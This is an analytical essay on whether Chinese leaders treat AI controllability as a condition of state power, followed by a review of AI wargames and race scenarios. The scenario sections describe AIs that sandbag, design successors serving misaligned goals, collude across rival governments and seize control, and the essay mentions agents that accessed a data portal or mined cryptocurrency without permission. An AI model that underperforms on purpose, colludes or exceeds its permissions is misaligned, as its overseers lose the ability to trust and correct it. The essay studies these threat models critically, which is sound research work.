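A rival that can't tell whether control will hold has to act on its own beliefs about AI. China's leaders have published some of theirs, and they often write about control. The word 可控 (*kekong*, "controllable") appears in their diplomacy, in speeches to the Communist Party leadership and in technical standards. If they mean that AI adds to a state's power only when the state can direct it, Beijing already accepts a condition that the American commission left out of its Manhattan Project recommendation. But they could also be setting a rule for companies, or taking a position that appeals to other countries.

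### Three senses of *kekong*

The Chinese word *kekong* (可控) combines 可, "can be", and 控, "control". A writer can call something *kekong* without specifying who controls it or what could go wrong, and Chinese officials use the word and related terms in at least three senses.

| Sense | Typical phrase | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| People can direct and stop the system | 始终处于人类控制之下, "always under human control" | 失控 (*shikong*), the system gets out of control |
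| China can make and maintain the technology without foreigners | 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*), "independent and controllable" | A foreign government cuts off chips or software |
| Content and companies answer to the Party | 管控 (*guankong*), "manage and control", among others | A chatbot or its owner defies the Party |

A system can be controllable in one of these senses but not another. A model trained entirely on Chinese chips would still be *zizhu kekong* if it escaped from its developer. A chatbot that followed a user's request to write an essay against one-party rule would be under human control but would fail the Party's test.

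The first sense corresponds to the condition that the system does what its operators intend, and the third to the condition that the operators answer to the government. China has binding rules on the third. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A Chinese official would therefore be unlikely to overlook the risk of capture by a company.

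English translations can obscure the second sense because 自主 can mean "independent" when it describes an industry and "autonomous" when it describes a weapon. A phrase about buying Chinese chips can therefore seem to be about self-directed machines.

### What the Foreign Ministry asks of developers

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023, China's main diplomatic text on the subject, calls on all countries to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" and asks developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Both passages use the first sense of controllable. The request for human control appears alongside requests for explainable models, accurate data, and technology that people can review, monitor and trace, so it looks like part of a regulatory program.

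In discussing power, the ministry worries about what other states will do with AI. It opposes using the technology to manipulate public opinion or intervene in another country's affairs, and it opposes disrupting the global AI supply chain. The Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, is a little more pointed. It objects to states using their AI *advantage* (人工智能技术优势) to manipulate opinion, while the official English omits "advantage". The ministry takes for granted that a state with such an advantage could use it. It asks major powers to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI, but it doesn't argue that an uncontrollable system would be useless to them.

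The initiative also asks countries to share AI technologies as open source. This is hard to reconcile with permanent human control, because a developer can't recall or stop every copy of a model that people have downloaded. The conflict hardly matters for a weak model, which needs somebody to run it, but would matter a great deal for a superintelligence. I suspect the drafters were thinking about access for poorer countries, not superintelligence.

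Chinese diplomats have repeated the wording ever since. The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) pairs development with "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". China's July 2025 action plan for global AI governance has almost the same list, as translated by the Chinese politics newsletter Sinocism (2025). That November, China (2025) submitted the 2023 initiative again as its contribution to a United Nations panel on science and technology.

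The formula is mainly a diplomatic position. It lets China present itself as responsible and costs Chinese laboratories nothing. Its repetition shows that the idea has survived for years in a bureaucracy that chooses its phrases carefully, but officials would also repeat a phrase that was merely useful.

### What Xi told the Politburo

Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, on April 25, 2025 are better evidence because his immediate audience was Chinese. He used *kekong* in two senses in them. CSIS, a Washington think tank, presents the Chinese report and an English translation side by side in *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*.

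Xi said that to "take the lead and gain an advantage" (占领先机、赢得优势), China must make breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. The Chinese sentence has the form 要……必须…… ("to do this, we must do that"), which states a necessary condition. He then called for high-end chips, basic software, and an AI hardware and software system that is 自主可控. The translators render this as "autonomous, controllable", but Xi meant independent of foreign suppliers.

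Xi discussed the first sense, control of the system, later in a passage about risks. He called for laws, ethical standards, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable and controllable"). In this speech he therefore treated control of the system as a regulatory aim and did not list it among the conditions for gaining an advantage, although he had a sentence where it would have fit. RAND's analysts similarly list loss of control separately from the wonder weapon.

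One could object that this reads too much into the order of a summary. Xi also told the Politburo to grasp the initiative in AI 发展和治理, "development and governance", together, and he might think it too obvious to mention that a country can't benefit from technology it can't control. But the same could be true of American officials who don't mention control, and the problem is that the assumption goes unstated.

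The advantage Xi described was also more modest than world domination. He wanted AI to transform industry and speed up research, and he gave the session an "application-oriented" theme. In the introduction to its translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) stresses that Xi wants China to achieve "superiority" in AI. The Chinese word, 优势, can also mean "advantage", but neither meaning implies a decisive strategic advantage. Thousands of factories could use AI profitably even if nobody knew how to align a superintelligence.

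### Loss of control in the safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架), which a national standards committee published in September 2024, takes the danger of runaway AI more seriously. It says it can't be ruled out that AI systems will acquire outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control. This is recognizably the failure that Katzke and Futerman fear. The 2024 version listed it as a risk, and the September 2025 revision made preventing it a principle, 可信应用、防范失控 ("trustworthy application and preventing loss of control").

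The 2024 edition also covers the other two senses. It warns that foreign export restrictions could cut off chips and software, and that generated content could threaten "ideological security". An official could therefore work hard on the framework for years while giving hardly any attention to the escape of an AI system.

The framework comes from regulators and isn't a binding law. It presents loss of control as a threat to society and to humanity as a whole. That goes further than most American official writing, but the framework doesn't state that a state would lose its own advantage. That claim would follow easily, but the drafters had no reason to make it because they were writing about safety rather than strategy.

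### Human command of intelligent weapons

Soldiers have more reason to connect control with power, since a weapon they cannot control may be worse than no weapon. The Party has also insisted since Mao that "the Party commands the gun" (党指挥枪), so an AI system that made military decisions by itself would violate political doctrine as well as being militarily unwise.

In a paper on military AI submitted to a United Nations arms control conference in December 2021, China said that weapon systems should remain under human control and that people should be able to halt them at any time. It also asked major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" (绝对军事优势). If China followed this request itself, it would give up the advantage that AGI dominance is supposed to bring.

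In 2018 China proposed to define lethal autonomous weapons by five features, one of which was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. It supported a ban on using such weapons, but not on developing them. Few armies would want a weapon they couldn't switch off, so China would have given up almost nothing by accepting a ban on weapons that met this definition.

Professional military writing is more revealing, because the people who write it want to win wars. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by Sam Bresnick of CSET, found defense experts worrying that AI systems weren't yet trustworthy enough, and that this and other technical problems could keep China from getting the full benefit of military AI. In this literature, controllability is close to a condition of power, since the experts see an unreliable system as an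 advantage China doesn't yet have, rather than an advantage with a separate risk attached.

But they were writing about systems that recognize targets or advise commanders. Someone can believe that a drone must be reliable to be useful without having a view about superintelligence. Other Chinese strategists have been drawn to speed. Elsa Kania reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some of them expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow, which would pressure commanders to give up some of the control that the diplomats promise.

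Chinese state media often present loss of control as an American problem. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (Chen, 2026), a program for the state broadcaster CCTV, recounts a CNN report that an American military AI system had mistaken a merchant ship's cargo for nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the intelligence. The program also covers the OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government health data portal in June and the break-in at Hugging Face. A Chinese viewer could reasonably conclude that AI is dangerous when handled carelessly. Alibaba's ROME agent, which tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission, suggests that Chinese developers can lose control of AI too.

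### The China-US dialogue of 2026

Chen describes on-and-off discussions of AI between the Chinese and US governments since 2023. Xi and President Biden agreed in San Francisco that year to hold official talks, which took place once, in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi and President Trump agreed in May 2026 to resume official talks on AI, and in Washington that September they agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

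Xi's wording changed slightly over the autumn. Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026) reports that he told Trump on September 24 that people must maintain their 管控 (management and control) of AI technology. This word is more bureaucratic than 控制 (control) and suggests regulation as much as command. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports that on November 19 in Shenzhen he said China and the United States should ensure that AI is 始终处于人类控制之下 (always under human control). The whole clause matches the 2023 initiative word for word, but Xi addressed it to the two governments, whereas the Foreign Ministry had addressed it to developers.

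That is a real change, because it makes control a joint responsibility of the two states most likely to build a superintelligence, but it is still a diplomatic position. Xi raised AI at the end of a list of areas for cooperation that included drug control and telecom fraud, and he asked for "communication and coordination". He didn't offer to stop or slow any Chinese project in return for an American pause. Such an offer would have been stronger evidence that he feared an AI system escaping human control.

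The US and Chinese governments don't agree on what to call their dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had accepted the term. Beijing calls the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes the Foreign Ministry as saying only that it "respects the US side's wording".

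Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI of every kind. When Xinhua reports that he wants to cooperate on farm products, energy and 超级智能 ("superintelligence"), it is translating him. Anyone looking for signs of a race in Chinese texts would therefore learn very little about Chinese ambitions from a rise in the number of articles containing that word after September 2026.

The Americans expect the US-China AI talks to cover control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would compare methods of testing models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He has also mentioned uncontrollable autonomous agents as a possible topic. Chinese officials put more weight on international standing. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important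 pathway' for global governance* reports that Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI governance and wanted the United Nations at the center. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary by the state-run China Economic Net, includes 系统安全可控 ("safe and controllable systems") among the core issues for the talks, but the dangers it lists are disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms and misuse.

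Both governments are still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. The ministries were thus dealing with control in the sense of 自主可控 ("independent and controllable") in the same week that Xi spoke of human control over AI.

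The table brings the texts together.

| Text | Main sense of control | Role of control |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Human command | Diplomatic position, and a regulatory aim for developers |
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Answerable to the Party | Binding regulation |
| Xi to the Politburo (2025) | Independence from foreigners, then human command | Independence is part of gaining an advantage. Human command is a regulatory aim. |
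| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised 2025) | All three | Regulatory aim |
| Paper on military AI (2021) | Human command | Diplomatic position |
| Military journals that Bresnick reviewed | Human command and reliability | Close to a condition of power, for ordinary military systems |
| Xi to Trump (September and November 2026) | Human command | Diplomatic position |

In the texts by China's leaders and diplomats, Xi directly ties only one kind of controllability to gaining an advantage, and that is independence from foreign technology.

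### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

A government that believed in the dominance claim would presumably try to build superintelligence first, so its actions might reveal more about its beliefs than its words do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, doubts that China is trying to build it first. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They find no Chinese secrecy or technology controls comparable to those of the nuclear arms race, and add that much of the lobbying about the race comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from it.

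Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, writes in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that the companies building China's most advanced models are all civilian, have few or no military links, and concentrate on civilian uses. He thinks officials in Beijing have heard of decisive strategic advantage but have probably not thought through its implications. If he is right, they probably don't have a settled view on whether that advantage depends on controlling the AI.

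Others point to Chinese talk of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report as a contrary source. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a beginning and the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Before that, Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance and Alibaba had written in a consultation draft, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, that AI might change the balance of power between states (改变国家间力量对比). They list the "ethical, order and security challenges" separately, as shared by humanity.

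CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work on China, says the Party treats AI as central to its competition with the United States. It also reports that Chinese developers have extracted capabilities from American models without authorization. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the Chinese are close enough behind to believe they can catch up.

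Some of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. China plainly wants to lead in AI, as Xi told the Politburo, and at least one major Chinese company says it wants to build superintelligence. There is much less public evidence that the Chinese state wants to build it first because it expects to dominate everyone else. CNAS's experts could therefore be right about the competition and Ó hÉigeartaigh right about its goal. One of those experts, Ruby Scanlon, has described a government "pushing this diffusion agenda", which fits Triolo's picture of a country more interested in using AI than in racing to build superintelligence.

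Triolo's article is less reassuring than its thesis, because he warns that neither country would let the other reach AGI first without responding, and that China might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close. A state that isn't racing could still accept the dominance claim and plan to stop whoever is racing. His point about civilian companies is also weaker than it looks, since an army can download an open model without any link to its maker.

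Even if China isn't racing, this doesn't show its leaders regard control as a condition of power. They may lack the chips. Xi admitted to "shortcomings and weaknesses" in core technologies, and his government has spent years under American export controls. They may also expect superintelligence to take decades, or think that factories matter more. Any of these would produce the same restraint even if the government had never thought about alignment.

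### Conviction and presentation

Speeches are weak evidence that a government believes in human control of AI, because one that only wanted to look responsible would make much the same speeches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of hearing Xi's Shenzhen sentence is 95 percent if he is convinced and 90 percent if he isn't. Hearing it should move someone from even odds to about 51 percent confidence that he is convinced. It would be stronger evidence if regulators held back China's best model for months because it had failed a test of human control. If the chance of such a delay is 30 percent under a convinced government and 3 percent under an unconvinced one, a delay should move someone from even odds to about 91 percent. The absence of a delay should lower their confidence only to about 42 percent, because even a convinced government might not have had occasion for one.

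Useful evidence therefore has to be something an insincere government would be reluctant to do. One example would be delaying a model because it failed a test of control in the first sense. China's regulators already check models for forbidden content, so blocking a chatbot for discussing the Tiananmen massacre would be evidence only about control in the third sense. It would help to know how many models they have held back for each reason, and how much the state spends on alignment compared with chips.

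The incident channel will be another test. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. China could receive American warnings without losing anything, but reporting that a Chinese agent had escaped would be embarrassing, especially after state television had covered the American cases so heavily.

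Military practice would be even more informative, though outsiders rarely see it. If the army bought only AI systems that officers had shown they could halt, and rejected faster ones that failed this test, it would be treating control as a condition of usefulness. If commanders in exercises routinely saved time by letting the system decide, that would suggest the army does not treat control this way.

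The best test may come if China gets all the chips it wants. Continued restraint would be harder to attribute to a shortage. A sprint toward superintelligence would be harder to interpret, because its leaders could have forgotten about control, or could care deeply about it and believe they had achieved it.

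## What wargames and race scenarios do with misalignment

No government has yet had to decide whether to trust a superintelligence, so researchers explore the decision through wargames and written scenarios. In a wargame, or tabletop exercise, players take the roles of presidents, company executives and sometimes the AI itself, and respond to events in the game. In a written scenario, the authors make every choice and tell the result as a story.

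Someone has to decide whether the AI in a wargame is aligned. The designers can fix the answer in advance, or leave it to a dice roll or to the person who plays the AI. If the rules guarantee that the AI obeys, players will mostly argue about who should own it. If it might be misaligned, they also have to decide whether to use it at all, and the state that builds it first may lose as a result.

### Games with rival teams

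In Intelligence Rising, teams representing governments and AI companies compete to develop powerful AI. In 2024 its facilitators published lessons from 43 games they had overseen in four years. In these games, races were destabilizing, and companies' interests were hard to reconcile with their governments' interests. Teams often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change a game's course.

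These lessons rest on the facilitators' experience, and they concern how people behave in a race more than how AI does. They are hard to interpret even as evidence about people. Players may cheat on a treaty more readily than presidents would, because they face no consequences after the game ends. But they can also negotiate with a rival across the room, which may make cooperation easier than it would be in reality.

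In the AI Futures Project's crisis simulation, one player acts as the AI. Adler describes playing that role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, also by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Adler began by rolling dice to determine whether the AI he played shared human values, and the roll made it misaligned. The designers used dice because they believe, as Adler does, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want.

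Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. A game may therefore understate both how dangerous a misaligned system would be and how much an obedient one could do for its owner. When a player announces that the AI has found every enemy submarine, someone has to decide whether the plan works. A game therefore can't test whether such plans would work in reality, which is largely what the dominance claim is about.

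Games are better at showing how people treat a system they can't see inside. In one AI Futures game, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know that. Whenever the Western governments tried to draw out more of the AI's abilities, its player announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The other Western players were horrified and assumed the AI was misaligned. Its player explained afterward that the AI had been ensuring a smooth transition to a world with AGI.

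An aligned system that holds back looks much like a misaligned one that is waiting for an opportunity. A government that can't tell which it has might shut down the system that could have made it dominant. Solving alignment would then not be enough for dominance, because the operators would also have to know that they had solved it.

In another game, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to start an intelligence explosion because they didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences. An AI that designs its successor faces an alignment problem too. If real systems made the same choice, the fast explosion on which Aschenbrenner's military argument depends might stall without anyone ordering a halt. But a few human players made this choice, and they may have been more cautious than a real system would be.

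Two other runs differed in which government took the danger seriously. In one, an unusually competent American executive that was worried about extinction led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had these qualities and considered both extinction and American dominance unacceptable, but the AIs won easily when everyone else behaved roughly as players expected their real counterparts to.

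One explanation is that China had much less leverage than the United States. If so, caution helps most in the country that is ahead, which somewhat supports the case for having a careful country in the lead. But the players also differed between runs, and the AI's goals came from a random draw, so two games can't show which difference mattered.

### RAND's crises

RAND's games begin after something has gone wrong. RAND researchers have run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. Participants face an acute crisis for American national or economic security that also signals movement toward a world transformed by AI, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion as they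 work out what the crisis means for the country.

Robot Insurgency is the game closest to the control problem. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of it. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and recommended a US government response.

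Every seat on that committee belongs to an American official, so no player speaks for the AI or for China. This makes the exercise more realistic for officials, who would face this kind of meeting, but it leaves out an opponent who can adapt. The AI exists only in a briefing paper and does what the designers wrote, whereas Adler could change his plans when the humans changed theirs.

Wargames are well suited to finding out what a government would lack in an emergency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on a game about AI and biological threats to propose better monitoring of proliferation, earlier warning of outbreaks, and more intelligence and counterintelligence. Such proposals can be useful even if the crisis is unlikely.

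RAND puts different crises in different games, much as its list of five problems separates wonder weapons from loss of control. A committee that spends one session on AI systems that escape human control may never have to consider how those systems would affect the military plans it discussed in another. RAND could still connect the two problems, since Rich Girven expects later reports to draw practical recommendations from all the scenarios.

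### A workshop where the rules guaranteed control

The most revealing example of how the control assumption gets into an exercise is a one-day workshop held in Ottawa in March 2025, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe in *AI National Security Scenarios*. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, ran it with the Privy Council Office, which supports the Canadian prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

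The designers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of controllability and three arrangements of leading developers, which gives 5 × 2 × 3, or 30, possible futures. They chose five for discussion, all set in 2030, and three of these involve superintelligence:

- In Hypercompetition, two or more states or companies control superintelligences of similar strength.
- In Hyperpower, one state or company controls the only superintelligence.
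- In Rogue ASI, nobody can control the superintelligence, or superintelligences, that people have built.

In the two controllable cases, the designers stipulate that whoever controls a superintelligence has "effective omnipotence" over anyone who doesn't. This is the dominance claim, and the rules assume its main condition, that humans can control the system. The designers call human control of ASI highly unlikely, at least if ASI arrives soon, and say they included it because some companies and policymakers are hoping for it. They also say that current efforts to build such systems depend on controllability to go well.

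The designers consider the chance of controlling a superintelligence very low, but a reader who skimmed the list of scenarios could get the opposite impression. Four of the five scenarios, including two of the three with superintelligence, assume that people can mostly control the AI systems. A reader who treated the scenarios as equally likely would put the chance of controlling a superintelligence at two in three.

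Even when control of the AI is guaranteed, different actors can gain the advantage. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect whichever faction controls the first superintelligence to eventually control both its government and the AI companies. In a version of Hypercompetition with five companies, governments either leave the companies alone or come under their power. If the United States and China each control a superintelligence, neither can be confident of winning a war, so they might settle into a stable standoff or stumble into a catastrophe.

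In Rogue ASI, a government may gain for a while by helping the system, much as Gloor suggests, but only until robots can replace its people. The system also tries to stop rival superintelligences from appearing and may bargain with them if it fails.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that a world with both controlled and uncontrolled systems would be unstable because either kind might disable the other. The owners of a controlled system therefore make it one of their first priorities to stop anyone from creating an uncontrolled one. This implies that a state that had solved control would still have reason to fear an uncontrolled system built by another state.

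Once the rules had settled whether people could control the system, the discussion groups treated nationality as the main question. The group discussing a Chinese superintelligence identified no benefits. Some members called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and some said it would mean the end of the world. They described the United States as an ally whose values would make an American system less dangerous.

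The group with an American superintelligence, however, agreed that the chief executive of one company would have ultimate control, and some members foresaw a military coup, or a nuclear attack by a rival trying to act before the gap grew too wide. Participants thought the belief that someone had a superintelligence could start a war even if nobody had one. By the end of the day, one participant had concluded that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest actors had superintelligence, and a state that wants dominance is trying to create that situation.

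The table compares the exercises.

| Exercise | Players | Role of the AI | How alignment is settled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, 43 games | Teams for governments and companies | A technology that teams develop | Part of the catastrophic risk that teams try to manage | Varied, with agreements often under strain |
| AI Futures, cautious United States | Governments, companies and others | A player | Left open, so the AI can be an opponent | Humans won after a pause |
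| AI Futures, cautious China | Governments, companies and others | A player | Random draw of goals | AIs won |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency, four runs | American officials | Part of the crisis | Written by the designers | Recommendations to the president |
| CIGI workshop, one day | About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives | Part of the scenario | Fixed separately for each scenario | Lists of risks and policies |

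### The two endings of AI 2027

Written scenarios can follow the advantage further than a game that has to finish in a day. In AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the race. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has stolen one of OpenBrain's models and is about two months behind. In late 2027, researchers at OpenBrain find evidence that their best system, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story then splits in two.

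In the race ending, the committee continues because it fears losing to China. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. The United States seems to be ahead, and Agent-5 gives its leaders excellent advice, but the AI already holds the advantage. China's best system is also misaligned.

The two systems then help their governments negotiate an end to the arms race. The treaty replaces both with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, which is meant to keep the peace but whose goals are a compromise between those of the two misaligned systems. This is the case of two escaped systems that bargain, except that both governments believe they made the bargain themselves. People grow more confident with every week that passes without "dramatic AI treachery". In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and neither government survives.

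In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain investigates Agent-4, confirms that it is misaligned and shuts it down. Washington makes up for the lost time by giving OpenBrain most of its American competitors' computing power. The company goes back to weaker models and builds new ones whose reasoning people can read. By 2028, OpenBrain has an aligned superintelligence, while DeepCent still has a misaligned one.

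The two systems also make a secret deal in which the Chinese system agrees to betray the Communist Party in return for a share of the resources of deep space. A nearly bloodless coup, helped by drones, later brings down the Party and leads to elections. A world government forms under the name of the United Nations, but the United States is plainly in charge.

| Turn in the story | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
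|---|---|---|
| After the warning about Agent-4 | OpenBrain keeps its lead and loses control | OpenBrain gives up time and keeps control |
| Next generation of AI | Agent-5 holds the advantage, though Washington appears to | The United States holds a smaller advantage that it can use |
| Negotiations with China | Both AIs gain at both governments' expense | Washington and the Chinese AI gain at Beijing's expense |
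| 2030 | Both governments are gone | The Party has fallen, and the United States leads |

The slowdown ending comes close to confirming the dominance claim, but that result depends on the American system being aligned and the Chinese system being misaligned, since the Chinese system's disloyalty brings down the Party. If both systems had been loyal, the same negotiations might have produced a balance of power. The United States can also pause at the critical moment and still win because it has enough spare computing power. With a smaller reserve, the pause could have given China the lead.

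Capture remains a danger even after the American victory, and the ending is happy only because the committee that commands the aligned system behaves well.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later variation on AI 2027, adds two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind OpenBrain. With China, this makes a four-way race. If OpenBrain paused for a few months, it would now lose its lead at home as well as abroad. Other American companies would still have advanced AI if Agent-4 escaped, but they would help Washington only if their own systems were under control. Agent-4's fate also differs from AI 2027's slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain shuts it down.

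### AI 2040 and the decision not to race

In July 2026 the same group published AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario in which the leading powers call off the race, so nobody wins. According to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, it argues for an international deal that postpones superintelligence until 2040. In an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo stresses that Plan A is a proposal, not a prediction. He also discusses how the United States and China might agree to slow down, and what is likely to happen if they don't.

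In AI 2027, who holds the advantage depends mostly on whether the AI system obeys. In AI 2040, much depends on whether governments make an agreement and keep it. Under that agreement, no state gets a superintelligence early, so none has to bet on controlling one. But the plan still needs researchers to make progress on alignment in the extra years. Otherwise, states would face the same choice in 2040 about whether to bet on controlling a superintelligence.

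The plan's political assumptions are as open to challenge as Aschenbrenner's assumptions about control. The games offer a little evidence for both sides. Humans won when a cautious United States led a pause, but players in Intelligence Rising found it harder to maintain agreements than to make them.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios, each with two endings. In one, Plateau, AI runs into technical limits before reaching superintelligence and settles into useful but narrow applications. American investment stalls, and Europe gains by building on open-source models. The advantage goes to whoever makes good use of ordinary AI, as Ding would expect. Leaving out this scenario would make the dominance claim look more urgent than it may be.

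### What these exercises can show

None of this work can show how likely misalignment is. Suppose dice make the AI misaligned in 10 of 20 games, and it takes over in eight of those 10 and in none of the others. The AI takes over in 40 percent of games, but only because the dice made it misaligned half the time. If the real chance of misalignment were 10 percent, the same results would imply an 8 percent chance of takeover, and if it were 90 percent, a 72 percent chance. At best, the games show how often people lose to a misaligned system, which is 80 percent in this example, and even that figure depends on who plays the AI and what the facilitators let it do.

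The small number of runs is another problem. If half of all possible committees would make a certain mistake, four committees in a row would all make it about 6 percent of the time. Four runs of Robot Insurgency are enough to find mistakes that designers hadn't thought of, but not to estimate how common they are. In one open-source simulation, AI agents play instead of people, and a jury judges their behavior and updates the world each turn. That could make many more runs practical, but games played under the same rules would all share the same assumptions.

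The scenarios and the games also influence each other. AI 2027 drew partly on wargames, along with trends and expert feedback, and Adler's game then took its pace from AI 2027. A game that unfolds much as the scenario did is only weak confirmation, because the two share assumptions and some authors. Readers of AI 2027 have also suggested strategies that no player had tried in the project's games, perhaps only because the players hadn't thought of them.

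Defenders of this work usually say its purpose is to expose hidden assumptions. That is a good defense of the Ottawa workshop, because a strategist can write "acquire AGI" without mentioning control but has to consider it when filling in a table with one row for controllable systems and another for uncontrollable ones. Girven similarly describes the RAND reports as evidence about human reasoning, which a game can provide without predicting anything about AI.

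A game can also show people that their usual methods fail. When 19 animal movement leaders played an AGI wargame in Warsaw in September 2025, great-power moves and food supply shocks kept overriding their efforts, and mass campaigns struggled against political crackdowns. The players could learn from this without believing that events would go that way.

The defense is weaker when an exercise persuades people that its ending will happen. A detailed story feels more believable than a bare claim, even though each added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent. Someone who finishes AI 2027 convinced that Chinese and American AIs will conspire has learned what its writers can imagine, and should ask for the argument behind each step.

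Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they are highly uncertain. The AI Futures Project says his 2021 forecast for 2022 to 2026 has held up well. That is a good reason to take his views on the pace of AI seriously, but a weaker reason to trust him on whether a superintelligence would obey, because no forecast about that can be tested yet.

The same standard applies to those who expect dominance. Aschenbrenner's replay of the twentieth century in ten years is also a scenario, and its ending depends just as much on its author's choices. It is also unfair to reject a whole scenario because one premise looks absurd. Different events could lead to the same ending, so the premise matters only to the extent that the ending depends on it.

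Wargame designers could get better evidence about the control assumption by changing one thing at a time. They could give 20 groups the same crisis and the same test results, but make the AI aligned in ten games and misaligned in the other ten, without telling the players which they had. If eight groups in each set chose to rely on the AI, their trust would not depend on whether it was aligned. Designers could then tell half the groups that China was two months behind and the other half that it was two years behind, to test whether fear of losing makes players discount a warning they would otherwise have heeded.
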